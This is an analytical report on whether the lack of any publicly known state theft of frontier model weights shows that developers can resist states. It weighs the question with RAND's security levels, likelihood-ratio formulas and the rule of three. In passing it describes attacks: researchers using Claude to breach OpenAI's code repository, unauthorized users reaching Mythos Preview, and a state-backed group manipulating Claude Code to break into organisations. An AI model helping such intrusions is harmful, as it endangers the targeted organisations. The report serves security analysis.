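# Whether the absence of any publicly known theft of frontier AI model weights shows that developers can resist states

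## What the public record contains and what it is asked to show

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns by training on very large amounts of data. They hold the model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability and keep the weights closed. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use the leading models by sending requests to a server, and they never receive the weights.

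As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier developer's closed weights. This might mean that developers can keep states out, or that a state has already taken a model and kept quiet about it. How far the public record supports either conclusion depends first on what it covers, which is less than it may seem.

### What weights are worth to a state

The most detailed public study of the problem comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. Its case for guarding weights above everything else is economic. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and a long series of technical improvements, and the weights are the product of all that spending. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and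 both are now old models. A thief gets the model without paying to train it. RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The thief also needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough to memorize, while the weights run to terabytes.

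The developer also can't control how a stolen copy is used. OpenAI or Anthropic can monitor how customers use a model, block an account, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But monitoring and blocking work only on the developer's own servers, and someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

A state would probably steal a model to use it privately rather than to make money. It could use the model in espionage and cyber operations, in weapons research, or to help domestic companies catch up. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that the public could not otherwise get and that performs unusually well for its cost. Anthropic held its Mythos Preview model back from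 general release in April 2026 because of its offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that leading AI companies had made discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems. A state with its own copy of a model that can make such discoveries could look for them itself and keep them secret.

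How long stolen model weights stay valuable depends on how they are used. In economic competition they lose value quickly as newer models overtake them, but for an attack on a power grid it does not matter much that a better model came out six months later.

Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but a developer has no similar way to disable stolen weights. Training a better model leaves the stolen copy as capable as it was. The developer also cannot get the weights back, because that would mean finding and destroying every copy inside a foreign government's systems.

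### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attackers by skill and resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It pairs them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing defences that should stop the matching class. The classes mark points along a continuum, so a real attacker can fall between two of them.

| Security level | Matching attackers | What defences at this level should do |
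|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | They can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | They can likely stop most attacks that are untargeted or involve moderate effort. |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | They can likely stop criminal groups or a disloyal employee. |
| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | They can likely stop most of the routine operations of a capable state. |
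| SL5 | OC5: the most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | They might plausibly stop most of the operations such a state cares about most. |

RAND says that defences at SL3 and SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks they are designed for, but it describes an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The caution is understandable because an OC5 operation can involve up to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and as much as $1 billion on it. They can also use infrastructure that the state has built up over decades, legal cover and the interception of communications.

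For the question of states, the line between SL3 and SL4 matters most. A developer could defeat every criminal gang that ever came after it and still have no defence that a foreign intelligence service would find difficult. Years without a criminal theft are therefore weak evidence about SL4 and weaker still about SL5. (Security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, in assessments that Anthropic disputes.)

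### What has leaked and what has not

An incident would break the clean record only if a government, or someone acting for one, stole a working copy of a leading model's weights from a developer that meant to keep them closed, and the public learned of it. Many incidents meet some of these conditions.

According to RAND, the weights of a model that ranked among the best of its day have leaked irretrievably at least once and "arguably" twice. A footnote identifies the two cases by citing news articles about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had offered its Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had put the files online for anybody to download. The Mistral case is presumably the arguable one. The company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.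 Both episodes show that a weights leak is permanent, but they show very little about espionage. In each case outsiders already had the weights, so nobody needed to break into the developer, and the leak became known because the leaker posted the files in public, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

Thieves have also taken other secrets from frontier developers. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. A former Google engineer took confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, but not weights. These cases count against the developers' security in general, but they do not establish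 that weights would be stolen too, because a text conversation or a design document is far smaller than a set of weights and far more people have reason to open it.

In 2026, three researchers with no state backing, from the small Indian security firm Hacktron, hacked OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September. They reached the company's internal code repository and then told OpenAI about the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Code is a different asset from weights, and the researchers were on the defenders' side, but a team of three is far smaller than the 1,000 people in RAND's top class of attackers. The incident is better evidence of weakness, at least in the systems they entered, than the absence of known thefts is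 of strength.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the defences around companies' internal models, lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, including a configuration mistake that revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early and the accidental exposure of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In the most serious, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and kept using it regularly, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed two weeks later. Someone working for an outside contractor appears to have helped them. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached beyond the contractor's environment or touched Anthropic's core systems. Because the group was using a model that ran on someone else's machines, Anthropic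 could cut off its access, which would not have been possible if the group had copied the weights.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also leaves the weights where they are. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is the closest the public record comes to a state tolerating the taking of frontier abilities, and it involved ordinary requests to the models.

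The *Financial Times* report that Faisal summarises was about as damaging an account of the leading companies' security as had appeared in the press by early December 2026. It quotes former White House officials who regard the companies as badly under-protected against states, but it does not allege that any theft has taken place.

### What it would mean to resist a state

The claim that developers are "secure against states" is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker, how long the attacker has, and how often the defence must succeed. Here, a serious attempt means a well-resourced state operation to copy a frontier model's weights, not routine probing or the theft of other data. Defences are resistant if they would probably defeat a serious attempt, and vulnerable if they probably would not.

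Under one demanding definition of "state-proof" security, from an online discussion, a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. "Top-priority" means one of the three cyber operations that the state ranked highest in a given year. Such an operation corresponds roughly to RAND's OC5, and defences that met the definition would be at about SL5.

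The definition assumes a formidable attacker but allows a fairly large chance of failure. Suppose that the attack never lets up and that each two-year period carries the same risk, regardless of what happened before. Defences with an 80% chance of holding for two years would then have about a 33% chance of holding for ten, and those with a 90% chance would have about 59%. A developer that only just met the standard would be more likely than not to lose a model within a decade. So neither a single theft nor a couple of years without a known one would prove how good the defences were.

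Developers may be unable to withstand a capable state's top-priority operations. Commercial models have to be online for customers, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. One participant in the same discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought it unreasonable to expect any file in use to stay secure against such an operation for two years, and expected companies to refuse the strictest measures anyway. If so, the practical question is whether developers could defeat the state's ordinary operations. A company at SL4 would be resistant to those but probably vulnerable to top-priority ones. The claim that a developer "can resist states" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of operation is meant.

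It is hard to test directly whether a developer can resist a state. A company can hire people to attack it, and reviewers can compare its controls with RAND's lists of measures, but nobody is going to spend $1 billion and several years on a simulated attack. The absence of known thefts is appealing as evidence in large part because it looks like the result of such a test, without the expense.

### "Not stolen" and "would resist"

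People often cite the public record to support both the claim that no state has stolen frontier model weights and the claim that a serious attempt would fail. The first claim is about the past and can be true by luck, so it does not establish what would happen if somebody tried.

A shopkeeper forgets to lock the back door for a week, and nobody tries the handle. All the stock is still on the shelves on Monday, but the shop would not have kept a burglar out. The full shelves are not evidence about the shop's security until someone finds out whether anybody tried the door.

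OpenAI's code repository was in much the same position before Hacktron got in. On the day before the break-in, nobody was publicly known to have entered the repository by that route. It would have been wrong to infer from this that an intruder would fail, because three people with a commercial AI model succeeded the next day.

The absence of any publicly known theft does not establish that no weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed. The public record would look the same if no state had made a serious attempt, if one had tried and failed without the public hearing of it, or if one had succeeded and the theft had stayed secret. Only a failed attempt would be some evidence that the defences work.

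## How the absence of a reported theft counts as evidence

The absence of a publicly known theft is evidence that developers can resist states only to the extent that weak defences would probably have led to a theft that became public. Judging this requires estimating how likely it is that a state has made a serious attempt, how likely the attempt was to succeed, and how likely a successful theft was to become public.

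### The likelihood ratio

Let *a* be the chance that a state has made a serious attempt by now. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, written *s_V* if the defences are vulnerable and *s_R* if they are resistant. Let *k* be the chance that a successful theft would be publicly known by today. The public can know of a theft only if somebody tried, the attempt worked and the secret came out, so the probability of a known theft is a·s·k. The probability of a clean record is what remains, 1 − a·s·k. Dividing its value for resistant defences by its value for vulnerable ones gives the likelihood ratio:

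likelihood ratio = (1 − a·s_R·k) / (1 − a·s_V·k)

Multiplying the prior odds that the defences are resistant by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into three to one, or 75% confidence, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If *a* is zero, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 1, so the ratio is 1. Nobody tried to steal the weights in that case, so no theft would be known however bad the defences were. The ratio is also 1 if *k* is zero, because the public would never hear of a theft even if states were copying a model every month.

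Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a serious attempt (*a* = 0.5), that it would succeed 80% of the time against vulnerable defences and 10% of the time against resistant ones, and that every successful theft becomes public (*k* = 1). The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so someone who began 50% confident that the defences are resistant should move to about 61%. The gain is small, even though no theft stays secret, because half the time there was no attempt for the defences to stop. Even if vulnerable defences always failed and resistant ones never did, the ratio would rise only to 1/(1 − *a*·*k*), which is 2 in this example.

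The table keeps the same success rates and varies the other two quantities. The values are illustrative, and realistic ones come later in the report.

| Chance of a serious attempt (*a*) | Chance that a theft becomes public (*k*) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in resistance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 61% |
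| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

A confirmed theft would be much easier to interpret. Its probability is a·s_R·k if defences are resistant and a·s_V·k if they are vulnerable, so *a* and *k* cancel in the ratio, leaving 0.1/0.8. The theft would therefore favour vulnerability by eight to one, even for people who disagree about how likely states are to attempt a theft (*a*) and how likely a successful one is to become public (*k*). Those people would still disagree about how strongly the absence of a reported theft favours resistance, because *a* and *k* do not cancel in that ratio.

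The formula simplifies by using the same *a* and *k* for both kinds of developer. A company with weak security is probably also worse at detecting theft, so thefts from vulnerable developers may be less likely to become known. If *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.9 for everyone, the ratio is about 1.5. If *k* is only 0.3 for the vulnerable developer, the ratio drops to about 1.1. Spies who prefer easy targets would raise the ratio, since a vulnerable developer would then have faced more attempts. If both kinds of developer were equally likely to face an attempt, the absence of a known theft would be evidence against the defences only if a theft from a vulnerable developer were more than eight times less likely to become known than a theft from a resistant one, and even then it would be very weak evidence.

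### The routes by which a theft could become public

A theft can come out in several ways, and it helps to estimate them separately. The victim may detect the theft (with probability *d*) and then it, or a government it has told, may disclose it (*r*). Somebody else may expose it (*l*), for instance a defector, a journalist or another country's intelligence service. Or a rival may make progress so sudden that outsiders work out where it came from (*g*). The theft stays secret only if every route fails:

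k = 1 − (1 − d·r)(1 − l)(1 − g)

Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of noticing a theft (*d*) and a 20% chance of telling the public if it does (*r*). The theft then has a 10% chance of becoming public through the victim. If each of the other two routes also has a 10% chance of making it public, *k* is about 27%. Because *d* and *r* multiply, a developer that would catch nine thefts in ten but disclose only one in ten of those would make only 9% of thefts public.

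Epidemiologists do something similar when a country wants to show that it is free of a disease. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* describes a method that models each component of a surveillance system as a tree of possible events and estimates its sensitivity, the chance of detecting the disease if it is present. For stolen weights, *k* is the combined sensitivity of everybody who might notice a theft.

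The formula treats the routes as independent, but they aren't. Once a company detects a theft, its engineers, outside investigators and some officials know about it, and any of them may talk to a reporter. A rival's suspicious new model may lead the company to recheck its old logs and find an intrusion it had missed. A service skilled enough to get past the company's monitoring is probably also careful about how it uses the model afterwards. The routes therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers *k* for given values of *d·r*, *l* and *g*. In the extreme case, where all three routes reveal the same tenth of thefts and no others, *k* is 10% instead of 27%.

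*k* also depends on when the theft happened. A theft from three years ago has had much more time to become publicly known than one from last month. The absence of a reported theft is therefore weaker evidence for the newest models, which a state would most want, than for older ones.

### The chance that a theft has already happened

Whether the defences are good and whether a theft has occurred are separate questions with separate formulas. Let *p* be the probability of a successful theft before one takes the silence into account. After silence it becomes:

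P(theft | silence) = p(1 − k) / (1 − p·k)

If the probability that a state has stolen the weights (*p*) is 30%, and the probability that the public would know about such a theft (*k*) is 25%, then a theft has occurred in 300 of 1,000 possible histories, and the public knows about it in 75 of those. Because no theft is publicly known, those 75 can be ruled out. Of the remaining 925 histories, 225 contain a secret theft, or about 24%. The absence of a reported theft therefore lowers the estimate from 30% to about 24%. If *k* were 90%, it would lower the estimate to about 4%.

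Veterinary epidemiologists use a similar calculation. Ausvet's online calculator, *Confidence of population freedom (NPV) for a surveillance system*, starts from a prior confidence that a herd or region is free of disease and updates it when every test comes back negative. It assumes that investigators follow up every positive result and rule out any false alarms. The formulas here likewise assume that no false report of a theft would stay in the record. The calculator also requires the probability that the disease has newly entered the population. For a developer, the equivalent is the risk of theft that comes with each new model and each further month of exposure, and the absence of reported thefts last year is not evidence about that new risk.

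On these assumptions the result can never be higher than *p*, so silence can't be evidence that a theft has happened. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains why. One's present estimate is a weighted average of the estimates one would hold after seeing the evidence and after not seeing it. If news of a theft would raise the probability that weights have been stolen, the absence of such news has to lower it, at least slightly. Some people read the silence as a bad sign because a really good spy would leave no trace, but a perfect spy would make *k* zero, which leaves the estimate at *p*. Anyone who thinks a secret theft likely needs to argue from the motives and skills of states, which are reasons for a high *p* to begin with.

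### Zero successes in a known number of attempts

So far *a* has stood for the chance that somebody tried. If people knew the number of serious attempts, they could use the "rule of three", a standard method for events that have not happened yet. If none of *n* patients suffered an event, one can be 95% confident that its risk is at most 3/*n*. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983 for cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatal accident. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

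If the risk of an event in each trial is *s*, the chance that it never happens in *n* independent trials is (1 − s)^n. The upper bound is the value of *s* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − s)^n = 0.05 gives s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch recommends this approximation for more than 30 cases. He applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

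The exact formula is better when there are only a handful of cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small medical trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no problems. With five attempts and no successes, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 60% and the exact formula gives about 45%. So even if five states were known to have made serious attempts and failed, the success rate could still be nearly one in two. Five is the smallest number of failures that brings the bound below 50%, which is roughly the threshold for calling a developer resistant.

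This calculation assumes that people would have known about a successful theft, but a developer can overlook a copied file. If only a fraction *k* of successful thefts becomes public, five attempts without a known theft limit the product s·k to 45%, not the success rate *s* itself. If *k* is 25%, the product can't exceed 25% anyway, so the absence of a known theft doesn't limit *s* at all. Even if all five attempts had succeeded, there would be a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that the public had heard of none of them. It would take eleven attempts without a known theft to make a 100% success rate implausible by the 95% standard.

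When a medical trial reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have had no burglary, burglaries there are at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports from doctors and patients to work out how common a drug's side effect is. Public knowledge of weight theft also comes largely from voluntary reports.

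The rule also requires a known number of attempts, *n*, and independent attempts with a constant risk of success. Espionage meets neither requirement. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many serious attempts there have been, and a service that fails can learn from the failure and try again.

With so few trials, the estimate depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible in a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But radiologists already knew that the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and including that knowledge lowers the upper limit to 0.11%. The paper treats prior knowledge as if it were a number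 of past cases, and the same method works for theft. It shows how two people can watch the same five attempts fail and still disagree about whether the defences are any good. If one person's background knowledge is worth eight successes in ten past attempts, the five failures lower that person's estimate of the success rate from 80% to 53% (8 in 15). If the other starts with the equivalent of one success in two attempts, the estimate falls from 50% to 14% (1 in 7).

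The paper also shows how a seemingly cautious assumption can make a positive test result too easy to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives the highest plausible rate of false positives, and using that rate put Casey's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the best estimate of the rate, which is lower, gave 5.3%, because a positive result is more likely to be correct when false positives are rarer.

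The same thing happens with *a*. A cautious analyst may assume that states have certainly made a serious attempt. In the table, with *k* at 1, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 lifts the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 4.5, so pessimism about the attackers makes the clean record look more reassuring. Winkler and colleagues propose being candid instead of conservative, which here means using the most accurate estimate in the formula, with its uncertainty, and not the most alarming one.

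### Sober on absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. His main example is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. Finding such a fossil is more probable if the species share an ancestor, so it would support common ancestry. It follows mathematically that not finding one is more probable if they don't, so an unsuccessful search counts against common ancestry to some degree. On Sober's charitable reading, the slogan means that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence.

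As long as a publicly known theft of model weights is more probable when defences are vulnerable than when they are resistant, the absence of one is evidence of resistance. This argument doesn't establish how strong the evidence is, and it could be negligible.

The absence of a reported theft is also evidence only if someone has looked for one. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Their absence is evidence that no bear has come by, but only for a person who went outside to check. It also stops being evidence if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, since the snow would then be smooth either way. An intelligence service that steals weights has every reason to cover its own tracks, and the more completely it does so, the closer *k* gets to zero. Most of the public has not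 checked for thefts and depends on the developers to look and to report what they find.

The most serious reply to Sober is *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008), which accepts his mathematics but denies that it is much use. How strongly a failed fossil search counts against a creature's existence depends on how likely the search was to fail if the creature did exist. That probability depends on where the creature lived, how its remains might have become fossils and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists will make different guesses about each. They agree on the direction of the evidence but not on its strength, and "without the magnitude", Strevens argues, they can't tell whether the creature never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. When a fossil does turn up, much of this uncertainty cancels out of the comparison, just as *a* and *k* cancel when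 a theft becomes public.

This describes the argument over weight security rather well. One person concludes from the clean record that the defences work, another concludes that nobody has looked hard enough, and they disagree because they guess differently about *a* and *k*. But Strevens's reply proves less than it may appear to, and he himself suspects that the strict view goes "a little too far". People who can't agree on the value of a·k can often agree on an upper limit for it. The ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − a·k), so anyone who accepts that a·k is at most 0.3 must also accept that the ratio is at most about 1.4, whatever they think of the defences, and that is too low for the clean record to be strong evidence.

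### Herley on claims that silence cannot refute

Sober's argument counts against the view that the absence of reported thefts is no evidence. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argues that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, so people can go on making it whatever happens. A successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, since an attack may succeed tomorrow. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. An expert who predicted that somebody would guess it has not been proved wrong, because the prediction had no deadline.

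"A determined state could take the weights" is a prediction of this type, because five years without a reported theft don't disprove it and fifty wouldn't either. Herley points out that a condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so loose that nobody can ever show it was met, since any failed attack can be put down to a lack of motivation. He is mainly concerned that security measures pile up, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding one but no period without attacks, however long, justifies dropping one. As a result, nobody learns which measures were useless.

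Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and says that without this assumption every claim about outcomes is unfalsifiable. The assumption is reasonable for an emptied bank account but doubtful for copied weights. In his scheme, one successful theft would refute the claim that a developer's defences are sufficient to stop a state. But if successful thefts mostly stay secret, that refutation may never come, and the claim becomes nearly as hard to refute as the claim that the defences are insufficient.

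Part of the best reply is in Herley's own paper. A claim becomes testable once it includes a time limit and the exact conditions under which the outcome should differ. A claim about weights also needs an outcome that people can see. "A state could steal this model" meets none of these requirements, whereas "An outside team with this budget and this level of access will copy a decoy set of weights within six months" could turn out to be wrong, and everyone would know by the end of the six months. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Popper's view of scientific theories and Lakatos's view of mathematical theorems to argue, similarly, that researchers should expect to improve security claims by finding counterexamples to them. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's code repository was such a counterexample, though it involved code rather than weights.

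Evidence can also count against a claim without refuting it. Herley's argument concerns what an observation could prove false, while the likelihood ratio measures how far the observation should shift a belief. Suppose there were five independent serious attempts, with the success rates used earlier, and no publicly known theft. If every success would have become public, the absence of a known theft favours resistant defences by more than 1,800 to 1. The claim that defences are vulnerable would still be unrefuted in Herley's sense, but almost nobody would have reason to believe it. If only a quarter of successes would have become public, the same absence favours resistant defences by 2.7 to 1.

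## Whether a state has tried, and why a successful one would stay silent

If no state has seriously tried to steal a frontier model's weights, there would be no known thefts by states however weak developers' defences were. The first quantity to estimate is therefore *a*, the chance that some state has made a serious attempt. Everyday attacks don't count as serious attempts, because a developer that has blocked phishing emails for years may still be unable to stop a thousand-person operation.

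### Evidence that states have tried

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister who runs China's main intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, publicly named two leading American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chen was warning of risks to China's own infrastructure and did not accuse anyone of using the models against it. But given how capable he considers these models, he has presumably thought about how to obtain one.

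Chinese services also have plenty of practice. In the year to March 2026, groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to the US security company CrowdStrike (2026). One of these groups repeatedly targeted North American technology firms and kept its access once inside. CrowdStrike's summary of the research describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" and names no operation against weights. Its press release on the same research was headed "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but the summary's milder wording is the better guide, since the company sells protection against such intrusions.

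Public accusations of AI theft do not always refer to model weights. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI", but the remark, which Anthropic quoted in a July 2026 statement, did not specify weights. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) and *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) both use "steal" in their headlines but concern distillation. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 does describe weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. But companies list possible risks when they prepare to sell shares, so Anthropic would probably have included that description whether or not it had ever caught anyone.

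Two other disclosures in the filing show why a state might want its own copy of a model instead of an account. In September 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing because they were using its service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customer access until the department lifted the restrictions, but a stolen copy would have kept working.

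The best targets may be models that nobody outside the developer can use. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that internal models are the most valuable ones to steal, including those that companies build to speed up their own AI research. Banerjee agrees only if the model has a large enough effect. If it made its owner's AI research five times faster, for example, a country that was behind could use a stolen copy to leap ahead. Without some such effect, he thinks early access may not be worth much.

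### Reasons to doubt it

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the American labs were very vulnerable to Chinese espionage. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that they were all "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. But Aschenbrenner thought China would gain little from stealing the weights of GPT-4 without knowing how to build it, and that the time to worry about weights was when a model could do AI research on its own. He also thought the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped how important AI would become, so it was not yet making its most extreme efforts. If he was right, the absence of known thefts in 2023 and 2024 was due more to a lack of interest than to the labs' defences.

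He considered algorithmic secrets, the technical methods behind the models, a more urgent concern than weights, and thought they were as valuable to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A spy who shared that view could spend years inside a developer's network without accessing the weights. Andreessen could therefore be right about the nightly downloads even if there has been no serious attempt, in the sense used here.

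These arguments are weaker now than they were in 2024. Chen's article suggests that by September 2026 the Ministry of State Security had noticed what the models could do, and the discoveries the NSA warned about in December 2026 would interest any intelligence service.

Theft may also not be worth the trouble. Banerjee points out that if openly published models are only a couple of months behind, the closed ones are worth little extra. Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up, and US agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. That is probably close enough for a company selling chatbots. Distillation is less useful to a military hacking unit, because nobody can distil a model they can't query, and Anthropic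 kept Mythos Preview from the general public.

Running a stolen model also takes advanced chips, and China does not have enough of them. This would be a serious obstacle to offering the model to a whole economy but a minor one to giving it to a few hundred intelligence officers. The shortage also makes theft more appealing, since a thief skips the training, which is one of the largest demands on its chips. The shortage should therefore lower *a* only slightly.

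### Saving a way in for a better model

A state might have found a way into a developer's systems and be holding it in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when the owner of such a secret entry should use it. In their model, the entry's Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if it isn't used now, and its Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if it is. The stakes vary from year to year and the owner knows only the current ones, so the best policy is to set a threshold and use the entry when the stakes reach it.

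Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the present value of one unit of gain a year from now. The entry is then worth

V = q·G / [(1 − w·P) + q·w·(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

The paper's example uses a die, so each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With *w* at 0.9, *P* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.45, the owner does best by acting when the stakes are 3 or higher, and has an 87% chance of acting within the first two years. AI is probably closer to another of the paper's examples, in which the six possible stakes double from 1 to 32, because each generation of models can do things that the last one couldn't. With those stakes and the same *w*, *P* and *S*, the formula gives a best threshold of 16. The chance of acting within two years falls to 53%, even though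 the way in is as good as before.

Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. A developer that suffered no theft during the GPT-4 years may have learned only that GPT-4 was not worth breaking in to steal.

If *P* is low, however, the owner should act at once, since the entry may soon stop working anyway. When the two researchers wrote, software flaws usually went undiscovered by others for years: in three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. AI models that hunt for flaws are shortening that time, which gives spies a reason to use their access sooner. States also don't always wait for the best moment. Axelrod and Iliev note that the Chinese army's everyday industrial espionage went ahead at moderate stakes, perhaps because its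 operators expected careless victims not to notice. The possibility that a state is saving its access is a good reason to keep *a* well below 100%, but it does not make an attempt improbable.

### What a thief could do with the weights

A state that succeeded would have several ways to use the model, and most of the valuable ones are invisible from outside.

| Use | What the state gains | What it risks if the theft becomes known | What outsiders would see |
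|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model secretly | A private tool for espionage, hacking or weapons research | Its way into the developer, and its relations with the United States | Almost nothing, or perhaps more capable hacking |
| Study it | The architecture and possibly some training methods | The same | Nothing |
| Train other models from it | Better and cheaper domestic models | The same, plus sanctions on the companies involved | Rapid progress, with distillation as a ready explanation |
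| Sell it to another state | Possibly $100 million or more | The same, plus its hold over the buyer's silence | Nothing at first |
| Serve it to the public | Little or no profit | The same, almost at once | A service that the developer can test |
| Release the weights | Damage to a rival's business | The same, plus its exclusive use of the model | The weights themselves |

Secret use suits a state best, because its army or intelligence service could use the model on problems that it would never show to an American company. Anthropic says that the most dangerous model China trains for itself might be one built in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry. A stolen model in the same hands would be just as hard to detect.

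Banerjee thinks that studying stolen weights would reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, unless the developer had trained it on internal documents that the thief could extract from it. A reader commenting on his essay doubted that even this would work. In any case, a spy who can reach the weights has probably taken the training secrets too.

A country with its own AI industry may profit most from a stolen model by using it to train other models. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would use a stolen internal model to teach smaller models that are cheaper to run. These smaller models would eventually reach the market. But Chinese companies have already been accused of distilling American models through ordinary accounts, so observers could attribute the new models' abilities to that kind of distillation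 rather than to stolen weights.

Selling the weights is risky because the buyer would know about the theft and could copy the file. Banerjee doubts that the market is worth much anyway, for the same reasons he doubts the weights' value to a state that already has good open models.

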